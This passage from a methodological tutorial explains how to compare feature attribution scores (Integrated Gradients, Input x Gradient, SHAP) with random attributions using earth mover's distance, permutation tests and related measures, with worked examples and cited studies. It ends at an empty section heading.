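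Shuffling also requires scores that differ, because if all features have the same score, every shuffle is identical to the original. Ties reduce the number of possible arrangements, which matters when there are few features. The Shapley values in the four-feature example, (0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0), have only 12 distinct arrangements, so a random shuffle matches the original a twelfth of the time.

Shuffling also assumes that any feature could equally well have received any score. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) discusses this assumption in an audit of scores for each step of an AI agent's attempts at household tasks in a text-based simulation. The scores may simply follow the type of action or the stage of the attempt. If so, real scores would beat shuffled ones without identifying which particular steps mattered.

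*Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (Han and Kim, 2026) found that whether a method appears to beat random attributions can depend on where the random attributions are placed. The paper studied models that read 512 letters of DNA and predict whether a protein binds there. The test measures how much the highest-scoring stretch overlaps the known binding site. For a site of 19 letters, a stretch placed uniformly at random has an average overlap of 19/494, or 3.8%. But the sites tend to lie near the middle of the input, and random placement with the same tendency gives an average overlap of 7.0%. Han and Kim also read results for two other proteins off a figure in an earlier study. The overlaps were 1.4 and 1.5 times the chance level with uniform placement, but 0.7 and 0.8 times with centred placement.

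Attribution scores can follow similar patterns across texts, such as high scores on the first few tokens regardless of content. To preserve such a pattern in the random attributions, an analyst can shuffle scores only among tokens in similar positions, or use the method's scores for another text of the same length.

### Random rankings and top-k sets

Many tests use only the order of the scores or the k highest-scoring features. The matching control is a random ordering of the features or a random set of k features. Neither control takes into account how large the scores are.

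In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) use random sets of tokens to test explanations of language models. They keep the 20% of tokens that a method scored highest, delete or replace the others, and measure how much of the model's original prediction remains. They then do the same with random sets of equal size. The sizes have to match because a larger set usually preserves more of the prediction, whichever tokens it contains. In their example, "gorgeous" and "seductive" preserve 79% of the prediction for a film review, and a method whose set beats 46 of 50 random sets has a win rate of 92%.

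A random set will sometimes be the right answer, and an analyst shouldn't discard it, because chance performance includes lucky guesses. The seven tokens of the nap sentence, for example, form 21 pairs, one of which is the two "great"s. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) follow the same principle in *CoSy*, which tests text descriptions of individual neurons in image classifiers. They generate images from a description and check whether the neuron responds more strongly to them than to ordinary images. Their random descriptions are labels drawn from the classifier's own categories, including the correct one. For 50 neurons whose correct labels were known, true labels scored 0.98 to 0.99 and random labels 0.44 to 0.49, where 0.5 means that the neuron doesn't distinguish the two groups of images. Comparing a description with real categories tests whether it fits the particular neuron, which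 a comparison with nonsense words could not do.

### The flat vector

The flat vector, which gives every feature a score of 1/d, is a poor substitute for random draws because hardly any of them look like it. It needs no sampling, and it is the average of uniform draws, symmetric Dirichlet draws and shuffles.

The simplest distance between two normalised attributions is the share of the total that would have to move to turn one into the other. On the nap sentence, Integrated Gradients is 0.14 from the flat vector and SHAP is 0.43. The uniform draw in the table is 0.26 away and the Dirichlet(0.05) draw is 0.70 away, although neither contains any information about the model. Distance from the flat vector therefore measures how uneven the scores are, and random scores can be uneven too.

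An analyst can make the same mistake without noticing by averaging a thousand random attributions and measuring the distance to that average, which is very close to the flat vector. The correct order is to measure the distance to each random attribution first and then look at the spread of those distances.

### Matching the draws to the data

Random scores should cover the same features as the real ones. Suppose a program pads the seven tokens of the nap sentence to a length of 512 and draws a random score for every position. About 99% of the random total then falls on padding, where the real scores should be close to zero. The distance would be large for any method, even one that scored the seven real tokens at random. The analyst should drop padding, special tokens and fixed parts of a prompt from both the real and the random attributions.

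The random scores must also be at the same level of detail as the real ones. *LEMON* (2021), which explains models that decide whether two records describe the same thing, scores whole words. To match scores like these, the analyst can draw one random score per word, or draw one per token and add up the scores within each word. With the second option, the average share of a three-token word is three times that of a one-token word.

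*Sentence-Level Attribution* sums the token scores of gradient-based methods within each sentence but draws one random score per sentence. A gradient-based method could therefore differ from the random scores just because longer sentences have more tokens. Drawing random scores for tokens and summing them by sentence would control for length. The same issue arises in tabular data when a program splits a categorical feature such as occupation into one column per value. Hwang and colleagues avoid it by computing SHAP scores for the original features.

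Images need more care because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar scores. A map of independent random pixel scores looks like static, so it differs from a smooth heatmap in texture as well as in where the high scores fall. Averaging the scores over patches makes the difference especially large. The average of 256 uniform scores between 0 and 1, one for each pixel of a 16 by 16 patch, typically varies by only about 0.02 around 0.5, so the random map becomes almost flat. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* reduces heatmaps to patches of this size before selecting the highest-scoring ones. In such a test, the analyst should draw one random score per patch rather than per pixel.

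Brain imaging has the same difficulty with maps of brain activity or tissue. *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation* explains that similarity between nearby regions reduces the number of independent values and so produces spurious matches between maps. Random maps must preserve this similarity to control false positives. One way to do this is to rotate the whole map across the surface of the brain, as *Five energy metabolism pathways show distinct regional distributions and lifespan trajectories* does. The equivalent for a heatmap is to shift it by a random amount and wrap whatever leaves one edge around to the opposite edge.

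Another solution is to generate new maps that are equally smooth. *The cellular correlates and adolescent reorganisation of cortical myelination networks*, a study of marmosets, measures how the difference between regions grows with distance and creates random maps with the same pattern. For a heatmap, an analyst can blur random pixels until they show the same pattern as the real map. The analyst can also replace the highest random value with the highest real score, the second highest with the second, and so on. This preserves the real scores, but the smoothness then needs to be checked again. Ruling out heatmaps that merely trace edges in the image requires a different test.

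### How many draws

A single random attribution is not enough, because it may happen to be unusually close to the real one or unusually far from it. In Zhang's audit, scores from a language model acting as judge had a median correlation of 0.11 with the measured effects of the steps, clearly more than chance when compared with 10,000 shuffles. Compared with one stored shuffle, the scores had an advantage of 0.03, with an uncertainty range from −0.03 to 0.27. Zhang cautions that the two comparisons also differed in other ways, so the number of shuffles may not fully explain the difference in results.

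The practical number of random attributions depends on whether each draw requires running the model. Basu and Chakraborty must run it on every random set, so they use 50 sets per input for large language models and 100 for smaller ones. With 50 sets, the smallest p-value (the probability of a result at least this good by chance) their formula can give is 1/51, or about 0.02. Measuring the distance between attributions needs no further model runs, so 1,000 draws per input take very little computation, and 10,000 are feasible if the analyst plans many comparisons. Using the same generated draws for all three methods also prevents one method from getting an easier set by luck.

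### Which random attribution to use

| Question | Random attribution | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does it matter which feature has which score? | The method's own scores, shuffled | The score values stay the same, so only placement can differ |
| Does the attribution as a whole differ from an arbitrary one? | Dirichlet(1) | Every normalised attribution is equally likely |
| Does it differ from an arbitrary one that is equally sparse? | Dirichlet with α fitted to the method | Average concentration is the same, and ties don't limit the number of draws |
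| Are the top k features better than others? | Random sets of k features | Larger sets have an advantage whatever they contain |
| Does the location of a smooth heatmap matter? | Shifted maps, or random maps of equal smoothness | Independent pixels would differ in texture alone |
| How uneven are the scores? | Flat vector | It is a fixed point of comparison, but not a test against chance |

Shuffling is the best default for comparing Integrated Gradients, Input x Gradient and SHAP when the distance depends on which feature has which score, because the three methods differ in concentration even on the nap sentence. Shuffling gives each method its own set of random attributions, so a larger raw distance doesn't by itself mean that a method is further from chance. When the distance uses only the score values, Dirichlet(1) is the better choice, and all three methods can share the same draws.

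## Measuring the earth mover's distance

The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the least work needed to reshape one heap of earth into another, where work is the amount of earth moved multiplied by the distance it travels. For attributions, the earth is the normalised score. In the four-feature example, the normalised Input x Gradient scores are (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0). We compare them with the flat vector (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), used in place of a random draw only to keep the arithmetic short. Feature x₁ scores 0.25 more than in the flat vector, and x₄ scores 0.25 less. If neighbouring features are one step apart, moving the extra 0.25 from x₁ to x₄ takes three steps, so the EMD is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75.

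### The transport problem

Let p₁ to p_d be the real normalised scores and q₁ to q_d the random ones. A transport plan is a table of amounts γᵢⱼ, each giving the mass that moves from place i to place j. The ground distance dᵢⱼ is the cost of moving one unit of mass between those places. The EMD is the cost of the cheapest plan, here in the notation of *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models* (2025):

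EMD(p, q) = min Σᵢ Σⱼ γᵢⱼ · dᵢⱼ

A valid plan must meet three constraints:

- γᵢⱼ ≥ 0, so no plan moves a negative amount.
- Σⱼ γᵢⱼ = pᵢ, so everything at place i gets a destination, which may be i itself.
- Σᵢ γᵢⱼ = qⱼ, so every place ends up with exactly the mass that the random attribution gives it.

This is a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem that ordinary software can solve exactly.

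Several plans can tie for the smallest total of mass times distance. Moving 0.25 from x₁ straight to x₄ gives a total of 0.75, and so does moving 0.25 from x₁ to x₂, 0.25 from x₂ to x₃, and 0.25 from x₃ to x₄. The tie disappears in other members of the same family of distances. *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* (Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon, 2025) gives the general Wasserstein distance, which raises each ground distance to a power and takes the corresponding root of the total. A higher power gives long moves more weight. With squared distances, the single long move gives a total of 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 and the three short moves give 0.75, so the distance is √0.75, or about 0.87. EMD is the Wasserstein distance with a power of 1, so a write-up that names only "the Wasserstein distance" should also give the power.

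Naumann and colleagues also mention the Sinkhorn version, which many programs offer because it is faster on large problems. It spreads out the transport plan, so its result is approximate. Using it is reasonable if the analyst applies the same settings to every method and every random draw.

### The shortcut in one dimension

When the places lie on a line with equal spacing, the analyst doesn't need to search for a plan. Let P_k be the sum of the first k real scores and Q_k the sum of the first k random ones. Then

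EMD = Σ |P_k − Q_k|, for k from 1 to d − 1.

Mass can move from the first k places to the rest only by crossing the gap between place k and place k + 1. If the first k places hold a mass of 0.75 and should hold 0.5, then 0.25 has to cross that gap under any plan. Adding up the amounts that cross each gap gives the total work.

| Scores | Total after x₁ | After x₂ | After x₃ | EMD to the flat vector |
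|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat vector | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Input x Gradient | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

With Integrated Gradients, for example, the differences are 0.08, 0 and 0.25. The shortcut needs only one pass through the features, so thousands of random draws per text take very little time.

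### Two distances with one name

These calculations move mass between features, which gives positional EMD. Score-value EMD ignores the features and compares only the two collections of score values. Each of the d scores is a mass of 1/d located at its value on the number line. To calculate the distance, an analyst sorts both lists, pairs the scores in order, and averages the absolute differences. The sorted Input x Gradient scores are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. They differ from 0.25 by 0.25, 0, 0 and 0.25, so the score-value EMD is 0.125.

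| Method | Positional EMD, order x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | Positional EMD, order x₃, x₁, x₂, x₄ | Score-value EMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input x Gradient | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.167 |
| Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

The second column of distances uses the same scores as the first, but with x₃ moved to the front of the list. Input x Gradient goes from furthest from the flat vector to closest, because most of its mass is now in the middle of the list instead of at one end. The model and the explanations haven't changed, so a positional EMD is meaningful only if the features have a meaningful order.

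Even when the features have a meaningful order, the distance depends on where the mass is. In a seven-token text, an attribution with all its mass on the first token is 3.0 steps from the flat vector. One with all its mass on the middle token is only 1.7 steps away, because the mass has less far to travel. A method that usually puts most of its mass on the first few tokens will therefore tend to score as further from random than one that puts most of it on the middle tokens.

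Score-value EMD has no such problem, but it ignores which feature has which score, and showing that is most of the purpose of an explanation. In the table it gives Input x Gradient and the Shapley value the same distance, because both consist of the values 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, although one gives the 0.5 to x₁ and the other to x₃. For the same reason, it is zero between any attribution and its shuffle. On the nap sentence, the positional EMD from the SHAP scores is 0.80 to the shuffle shown earlier and 0.81 to the uniform draw, while the score-value EMDs are 0 and 0.06.

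If a paper reports only "EMD", readers can't tell whether it used the score-value EMD or the positional EMD, and it is easy to compute the wrong one in code. In SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, the function `wasserstein_distance` returns the score-value EMD when given two lists of scores. To get the positional EMD, the analyst has to pass the positions as the values and the scores as their weights.

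### Choosing the ground distance

For images, the usual choice is the straight-line distance between pixels. This works well because a heatmap that misses an object by two pixels is much closer to correct than one that highlights the opposite corner. But in a map of independent random pixels, almost every pixel with too much mass has a neighbour with too little, so evening out the map takes little work. All such maps are therefore close in positional EMD to the flat vector and to each other. Comparing a real heatmap with them mostly measures how unevenly the heatmap covers the image, which is another reason to use shifted heatmaps or equally smooth random ones.

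Images also require more computation, because the one-dimensional shortcut doesn't apply to them. The transport plan has 4,096² entries, or about 17 million, for a 64 by 64 image and about 2.5 billion for a 224 by 224 image. Averaging the scores over 16 by 16 pixel patches reduces the larger image to 196 patches and the plan to about 38,000 entries, which makes a thousand random draws practical.

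For **text**, the number of tokens between two positions is easy to compute but hard to justify as a distance. In the nap sentence, the smallest possible move, one token to the right, shifts the score of the second "great" onto "nap" and turns a sensible explanation into a misleading one. Moving the score from one "great" to the other takes four steps, although both are the same word.

Another ground distance treats words as close when their meanings are similar. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) uses the Word Mover's Distance, which is the EMD between two texts when the ground distance between words is the distance between their embeddings. The Word Mover's Distance uses word frequencies as the mass, but an analyst could use attribution scores instead. Moving mass between the two "great"s would then add nothing to the EMD if both have the same embedding. This is helpful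 for finding which words mattered, but it is a defect if the analyst needs to know which occurrence mattered, as might happen with a long document that mentions the same name in several places.

**Tables** usually have no layout at all, since the order of the columns in a spreadsheet is arbitrary. The safest ground distance is then 0 for staying put and 1 for moving to any other feature. EMD becomes the simple distance used earlier for the flat vector, the share of the total that has to move:

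EMD = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

In the worked example, this distance is 0.25 for Input x Gradient and the Shapley value and 0.33 for Integrated Gradients, whatever the order of the features. For the nap sentence, about two thirds of the total credit has to move to turn SHAP's attribution into its shuffle. An analyst who knows more about the columns can, for instance, set the distance between two columns to 1 minus their absolute correlation. Moving credit between near-duplicates such as monthly and annual income then adds almost nothing to the total, which makes sense if an attribution method could have divided the credit between them in many ways.

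The 0-or-1 distance is also a sensible default for text, because it distinguishes features without assuming anything about how close they are. However, it treats every miss as equally bad. An analyst who prefers a distance based on token positions or embeddings should choose it before seeing the results, since the reordering example shows that the choice can easily change which method is furthest from random.

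### Mass, signs and length

The constraints of the transport problem can hold only if both attributions have the same total. Normalising usually ensures this, but can fail when an attribution's total is zero or very small. *AGOP-IxG* adds 10⁻⁸ to the total before dividing, to prevent division by zero. An attribution of all zeros therefore still has a total of zero after normalising, and one with a total of 10⁻⁸ ends up with a total of only one half. An analyst should check that each normalised attribution adds up to 1 before computing distances.

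A few versions of EMD allow unequal total masses. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2023) uses one that moves as much mass as can be matched, then adds a penalty equal to the difference between the totals multiplied by the largest ground distance. The penalty treats unmatched mass as if it had to cross the whole image.

The penalty matters if the analyst keeps the signs by comparing the positive and negative scores separately. In the nap sentence, tokens with positive scores have 34% of Input x Gradient's absolute total, whereas Gaussian random scores would give them 50% on average. With the seven tokens one step apart, the largest distance is 6, so the penalty alone is 0.16 × 6 = 0.96, more than the whole distance between SHAP and its shuffle. Normalising the positive and negative parts separately removes the penalty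 but hides the difference between 34% and 50%, so it is clearer to report the positive share separately. Score-value EMD avoids this problem because it treats a score of −0.2 as a point on the number line. The analyst can divide the signed scores by their absolute total and compare them directly.

The two versions of EMD also depend on the length of the input, in opposite directions. Suppose an attribution puts everything on the first token, and compare it with the flat vector:

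| Number of tokens | Positional EMD, unit steps | Score-value EMD |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| 7 | 3.0 | 0.245 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 0.020 |

Dividing the positional EMD by the largest possible distance, d − 1, gives 0.5 in every row. Multiplying the score-value EMD by d gives 1.5, 1.7 and 2.0, which are at least of the same order of magnitude. But neither correction makes a distance from random comparable across lengths, because random attributions are closer together when they are longer. The positional EMD between two independent Dirichlet(1) draws, divided by d − 1, averages about 0.04 at 100 tokens and about 0.02 at 400. An analyst should therefore compare each text's distance with random draws of the same length before averaging over texts.

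### How EMD differs from other measures

Suppose only the fifth token in a ten-token text is important, and an attribution gives it the entire score. One random attribution puts the entire score on the sixth token, and another puts it on the tenth. Their positional EMDs from the original attribution are 1 and 5. Every other common measure gives the same result for both random attributions, because it compares scores only feature by feature.

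| Measure | Depends on which feature has which score | Depends on how far apart features are | Use of the scores' sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional EMD | Yes | Yes, through the ground distance | Full |
| Score-value EMD | No | No | Full |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | Yes | No | Full |
| Cosine similarity | Yes | No | Relative sizes only |
| Rank correlation | Yes | No | Order only |
| Top-k overlap | Only for the top k | No | Only to pick the top k |

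The **Jensen–Shannon distance** compares each attribution with the midpoint of the two. It is the square root of the average of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how badly one distribution approximates another. With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 for identical attributions to 1 for attributions that share no features. Kamp and colleagues use it in a design close to a comparison with chance. They combine a method's scores over ten models trained with different random seeds, and measure how far the resulting pattern lies from one that represents no bias. The Jensen–Shannon distance is a natural choice for preferences among words, where no ground distance is obvious. The plain Kullback–Leibler divergence is less convenient because it has no upper limit, so a value of 1.5 is hard to interpret alone.

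**Cosine similarity** ignores scale. An attribution and a copy with every score doubled have a cosine of 1, so the measure is useful for attributions that haven't been normalised. *XU-RS* pairs it with a relative Euclidean distance, which is the length of the difference between two attributions divided by the length of the second. This distance does detect a change of scale. To accept that an attribution no longer depends on the number of integration steps, *XU-RS* requires a cosine of at least 0.99, a relative distance of at most 0.10, a rank correlation of at least 0.95 and a top-three overlap of at least 0.80. It describes these thresholds as operational choices. They are suited to checking whether two runs agree, but they don't indicate how far apart a real and a random attribution should be.

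**Rank correlation** is useful for comparisons with chance because its average against a random ordering is zero at any length. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses it to test whether heatmaps change as a network's trained weights are progressively replaced with random ones. It drops the signs first because sign conventions may differ between the two versions of the network. But rank correlation can't distinguish (0.90, 0.06, 0.04, 0) from (0.40, 0.35, 0.25, 0), and it is undefined for the flat vector, which has no order. **Top-k overlap** also ignores the order within the top k, and its chance level depends on the input's length. For the top three of seven tokens, random sets overlap by 43% on average.

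Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, tested EMD against five alternatives, including rank correlation. They first moved a spot of importance across a 32 by 32 image in 100 stages and checked whether the distance from the starting image kept growing. Then they added increasing amounts of noise to an image, with 50 repetitions at each level. All six measures passed both tests. The pixel-by-pixel measures probably passed the first one only because the spots were broad enough to overlap for most of the way, since these measures reach a constant value once two spots no longer overlap.

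Fel and colleagues decided against EMD because it takes too much computation, and used 1 minus the absolute value of the rank correlation instead. This measure wrongly treats a perfectly reversed ranking as a perfect match, because a correlation of −1 also gives a distance of 0. Their experiments include Input x Gradient, Integrated Gradients and a random control, but they measure distances between explanations from differently trained models, not between real explanations and random ones.

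A comparison with random attributions should report positional EMD together with either the 0-or-1 version or the Jensen–Shannon distance. If a method is far from random only by positional EMD, the result depends on the ground distance, and the analyst has to defend the choice of that distance.

### EMD in published tests of attribution methods

Published tests have used EMD mainly to measure how far an attribution is from a known correct one. The most detailed is *XAI-TRIS*, whose images contain T-shaped and L-shaped Tetris blocks. In the simplest of its four tasks, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other. In the hardest, the shapes can appear anywhere in any of four rotations. Each task comes with three kinds of background: independent noise, smoothed noise and photographs. The correct attribution is spread evenly over the pixels of the blocks.

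The paper takes absolute scores, gives both maps the same total, and uses the straight-line distance between pixels. It then converts the cost into a score:

score = 1 − EMD / (largest distance between two pixels)

A score of 1 means that the attribution covers the true pixels perfectly and evenly, but an uninformative attribution can still score well above 0. In a 64 by 64 image, the largest possible distance is about 89 pixels. If all the true mass lay at the centre, the mass of a flat heatmap would have to move about 24 pixels on average, giving a score of about 0.73. A method that scores 0.75 could therefore be hardly better than no explanation.

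*XAI-TRIS* guards against this with four controls that don't use the model: uniform random scores, the Sobel and Laplace edge detection filters, and the image itself. It tested sixteen attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and several versions of SHAP but not Input x Gradient, and none was best everywhere. The controls scored about the same as each other, and in some settings they matched or beat various attribution methods. With smoothed noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the attribution methods on the tasks with moving or paired shapes. The SHAP versions mostly scored alike. The box plots show the median and quartiles of each method's distance to the right answer, so they don't show how far its scores are from the random ones.

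The correct attribution for these images also differs from one that is faithful to the model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives a two-feature example. Let x₁ be a signal plus a disturbance, and let x₂ be the disturbance alone. A model can recover the signal exactly by computing x₁ − x₂, which gives both features weights of equal size. But x₂ by itself contains no information about the signal. Such a feature is called a suppressor. *XAI-TRIS* smooths the background on purpose to create suppressors, because pixels outside a block then help the model subtract the noise inside it. It counts any importance given to suppressors as an error. By this standard, the correct attribution in the example is (1, 0), and an attribution that reported the model's weights, (0.5, 0.5), would score worse. A poor score may therefore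 mean that the method is wrong about the model, or that the model really uses the background.

A related objection is that a model may rely on only some of the true pixels. If it recognises the T from its crossbar, an attribution that highlights only the crossbar is faithful, but some of its mass must still move to cover the stem. *XAI-TRIS* acknowledges this, and shows on a small image that highlighting part of a block gives a smaller distance than tracing its outline. It also reports the share of the attribution that falls on true pixels, which is 100% for the crossbar alone.

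*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) presents a platform that uses the same EMD score. Researchers can submit the code of a new method and see its results on a leaderboard, while the test images stay hidden. Besides the block images, the plans include brain scans with artificial lesions, where the task is to tell round lesions from irregular ones.

Gjølbye and colleagues use similar block images and lesion scans but report the EMD itself, divided by the largest distance, so lower is better. A result of 0.1 in their paper corresponds to 0.9 in *XAI-TRIS*. They also tuned the settings of every method, including Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, to minimise EMD on a separate set of images. This treats the methods equally, but the results show what they can achieve when the right answer is available for tuning, which it never is for a real model. The proposed method did best on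 most tasks, but with moving shapes on smoothed noise it only matched the two edge filters or did worse.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2023) reported average EMDs for one method, LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for partly hidden versions of an image. Their images contain circles, squares and crosses, and a fixed formula computes the label from the number of each, with weights such as 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. The correct attribution gives each shape its weight. With the fewest partly hidden versions, the average EMD to the correct attribution ranged from 0.29 to 0.87 over six combinations of images and formulas. With the most, it fell to between 0.04 and 0.09, and it stayed between 0.07 and 0.09 when a neural network replaced the formula.

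The study compared LIME with its own worst setting instead of with random scores. The drop in distance therefore shows that more samples bring LIME closer to the right answers, but it doesn't show whether LIME with few samples was better than chance. The study also aimed to confirm that those answers were right by showing that a trusted method agreed with them. This agreement supports the method and the answers together but doesn't test either separately.

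Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) ran a larger comparison in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, testing thirteen methods on images of similar shapes placed on up to 5,640 different textured backgrounds. They measured EMD and also the sum, over all pixels, of the smaller of the two scores. For normalised attributions, that sum is exactly 1 minus the 0-or-1 version of EMD, so the study in effect used two ground distances. Methods that pass the output back through the network (a group that includes Integrated Gradients) were more accurate but gave noisier heatmaps than methods that hide parts of the input (a group that includes KernelSHAP). *XAI-TRIS* found no such consistent winner. The two studies used different images, networks and definitions of the right answer, so a ranking by EMD on one set of artificial images may not hold on another.

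## Judging the distance against chance

On the nap sentence, the positional EMD between the SHAP scores and their shuffle is 0.80. Two random attributions over seven tokens, each drawn from Dirichlet(1), are 1.02 apart on average, so 0.80 is no evidence of anything unusual.

### How far apart random attributions are

In *Expected value of the one-dimensional Earth Mover's Distance*, Bourn and Willenbring (2019) calculated the average EMD between two distributions when every distribution is equally likely, as with Dirichlet(1) draws. They wanted to compare grades across university courses. In one of their examples, two classes of 30 students with the same grade average are 26 steps apart out of a possible 120. Two random sets of grades are also about 26 steps apart on average, so the classes are not unusually close, even though 26 is small compared with 120.

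For four features, the average positional EMD between two random attributions is 0.69. In *1-Wasserstein Distance on the Standard Simplex*, Frohmader and Volkmer (2019) derived exact formulas for this average and the spread around it. The table shows how the average depends on length and ground distance.

| Features | Positional EMD, unit steps | Divided by the largest possible distance | EMD with the 0-or-1 ground distance |
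|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 1.02 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| 12 | 1.42 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 4.39 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The average distance between two random attributions also depends on the Dirichlet concentration parameter, α. Erickson (2024), in *Expected value and a Cayley-Menger type formula*, uses the fact that the running totals of a Dirichlet draw follow a beta distribution, which makes this average easy to calculate for any α. For four features, the average is 1.23 at α = 0.05, 0.69 at α = 1 and 0.24 at α = 10. When α is small, each draw puts nearly all its weight on one feature, and that feature usually differs between two draws. A sparse attribution is therefore far from most others, whether or not it is related to the model.

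### From distances to a p-value

No fixed threshold works for every input, so the analyst has to build a null distribution for each one. This takes four steps:

1. Put the real attribution in a pool with m random ones, for example 999.
2. For each attribution in the pool, average its EMD to all the others.
3. Count the random attributions whose average is at least as large as the real one's. Call this number b.
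4. Calculate p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

If the real attribution were just another random draw, it would be equally likely to have any rank in the pool, so p would be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. An ordinary t-test on the 999 distances from the real attribution would be invalid, because the distances all involve the same real attribution and so aren't independent.

The added 1 counts the real attribution as one of the draws. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives the example of a researcher who tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each and calculates each p-value as b/m, without the added 1. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple testing can remove these. An analyst who tests thousands of texts would have the same problem.

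*More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) points out that more draws don't always make the test more sensitive. With 19 draws and a threshold of 0.05, the real attribution has to beat all of them, because 1/20 is exactly 0.05. With 30 draws it still has to beat all of them, since 2/31 is above 0.05, and any of the 11 extra draws could make it fail. It can pass without beating every draw only when there are at least 39. Using 99 or 999 draws avoids this problem.

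### The test on four features

In the four-feature example, we can list every arrangement of the scores instead of drawing shuffles at random. To keep the arithmetic short, we measure each arrangement's distance from the flat vector. This is a fair test because we treat the real attribution and its shuffles the same way.

The normalised Input x Gradient scores are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, which can be arranged in 12 distinct ways. The distance is 0.25 times the number of steps between the 0.5 and the 0. Six arrangements have a distance of 0.25, four have 0.50 and two have 0.75. The real attribution, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0), and its mirror image are the two at 0.75, so the p-value is 2/12, or 1/6.

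The Shapley values are the same four numbers, but with the 0.5 next to the 0. Their distance of 0.25 is the smallest possible, so all 12 arrangements have a distance at least that large and p = 1. Integrated Gradients gives four different scores, which can be arranged in 24 ways. Its distance of 0.33 is also the smallest possible, so p = 1.

| Method | Distance | Average over arrangements | Standard deviation | Effect size | p |
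|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input x Gradient | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 1/6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | −1.0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.19 | −0.9 | 1 |

The effect size is the distance minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. It measures how unusual the distance is, in units that don't depend on the length of the input.

The Shapley values are exact and follow entirely from the function, so a p-value of 1 doesn't mean they are random. The test only checks whether their distance is unusually large, which depends on the order of the features. If x₃ comes first, p falls from 1 to 1/6 for the Shapley value and from 1 to 1/12 for Integrated Gradients, but rises from 1/6 to 1/2 for Input x Gradient.

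The test also has little power, meaning little chance of detecting a real difference, when there are few features. Four different scores have 24 arrangements, and each has a mirror image at the same distance. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/24, or 0.083, so no attribution over four features can have a p-value of 0.05 or less. With five features the minimum is 2/120, or 0.017. Tied scores raise this minimum, as they do for Input x Gradient.

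Shuffling doesn't work with the 0-or-1 ground distance or the Jensen–Shannon distance, because every arrangement of the same scores has the same average distance to the other arrangements. The p-value is therefore 1 for any attribution, or noise if the shuffles are a random sample. These measures need Dirichlet draws instead, and the result then depends only on the sizes of the scores. Positional EMD can detect where the scores fall because some positions, such as the two ends of a text, are further from the rest than others are.

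### Many inputs

The analyst repeats the test on many inputs and averages the effect sizes. Reporting the share of inputs with p ≤ 0.05 also helps. This share should be about 5% or less if the scores are random.

With thousands of inputs, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose a method's attributions are on average 0.1 standard deviations further out than random ones. A typical real attribution is then further out than about 54% of random ones, which hardly matters in practice. The p-value for the average would be about 0.16 with 100 inputs and about 0.0008 with 1,000, although the effect is the same. The analyst should therefore decide in advance how large an effect has to be to matter.

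*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) compares two image methods, XRAI and LIME, and reports a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ for an effect size of only 0.039. The p-value doesn't show whether this difference is trivial. The paper equates an effect of 0.108, between XRAI and Integrated Gradients, with a 204% difference in performance, so 0.039 could be sizeable relative to the low scores involved.

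Running even ten thousand texts through one classifier supports a claim about that classifier but provides little evidence about other models. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 11 methods, including Input x Gradient and GradientSHAP, using eight blocks of results. With so few blocks, two methods had to differ by more than 5.34 places in average rank, about half the scale, for the difference to count as significant. On one metric, there was no evidence of a difference among the 11 methods (p = 0.57). Another result had a p-value of 0.011, which rose to 0.055 after correction for multiple tests.

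### Comparing the three methods in pairs

To find out whether SHAP is further from random than Integrated Gradients, the analyst should run both on the same inputs and, for each input, subtract one method's effect size from the other's, rather than subtracting raw distances. Some texts produce large distances with every method because they are long or short, or because one word dominates. Subtracting removes much of that variation, which would otherwise hide the difference between the methods.

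The analyst should also compare all three methods on the same inputs. If a saturated input gives an Input x Gradient attribution of all zeros, which can't be normalised, the analyst should leave that input out for the other two methods as well.

*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* tests the differences with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common choice. The test ranks the differences by absolute size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones have the higher ranks. Comparing three methods in pairs takes three tests, so the p-values need a correction. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, then raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match that value.

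### When SHAP disagrees with itself

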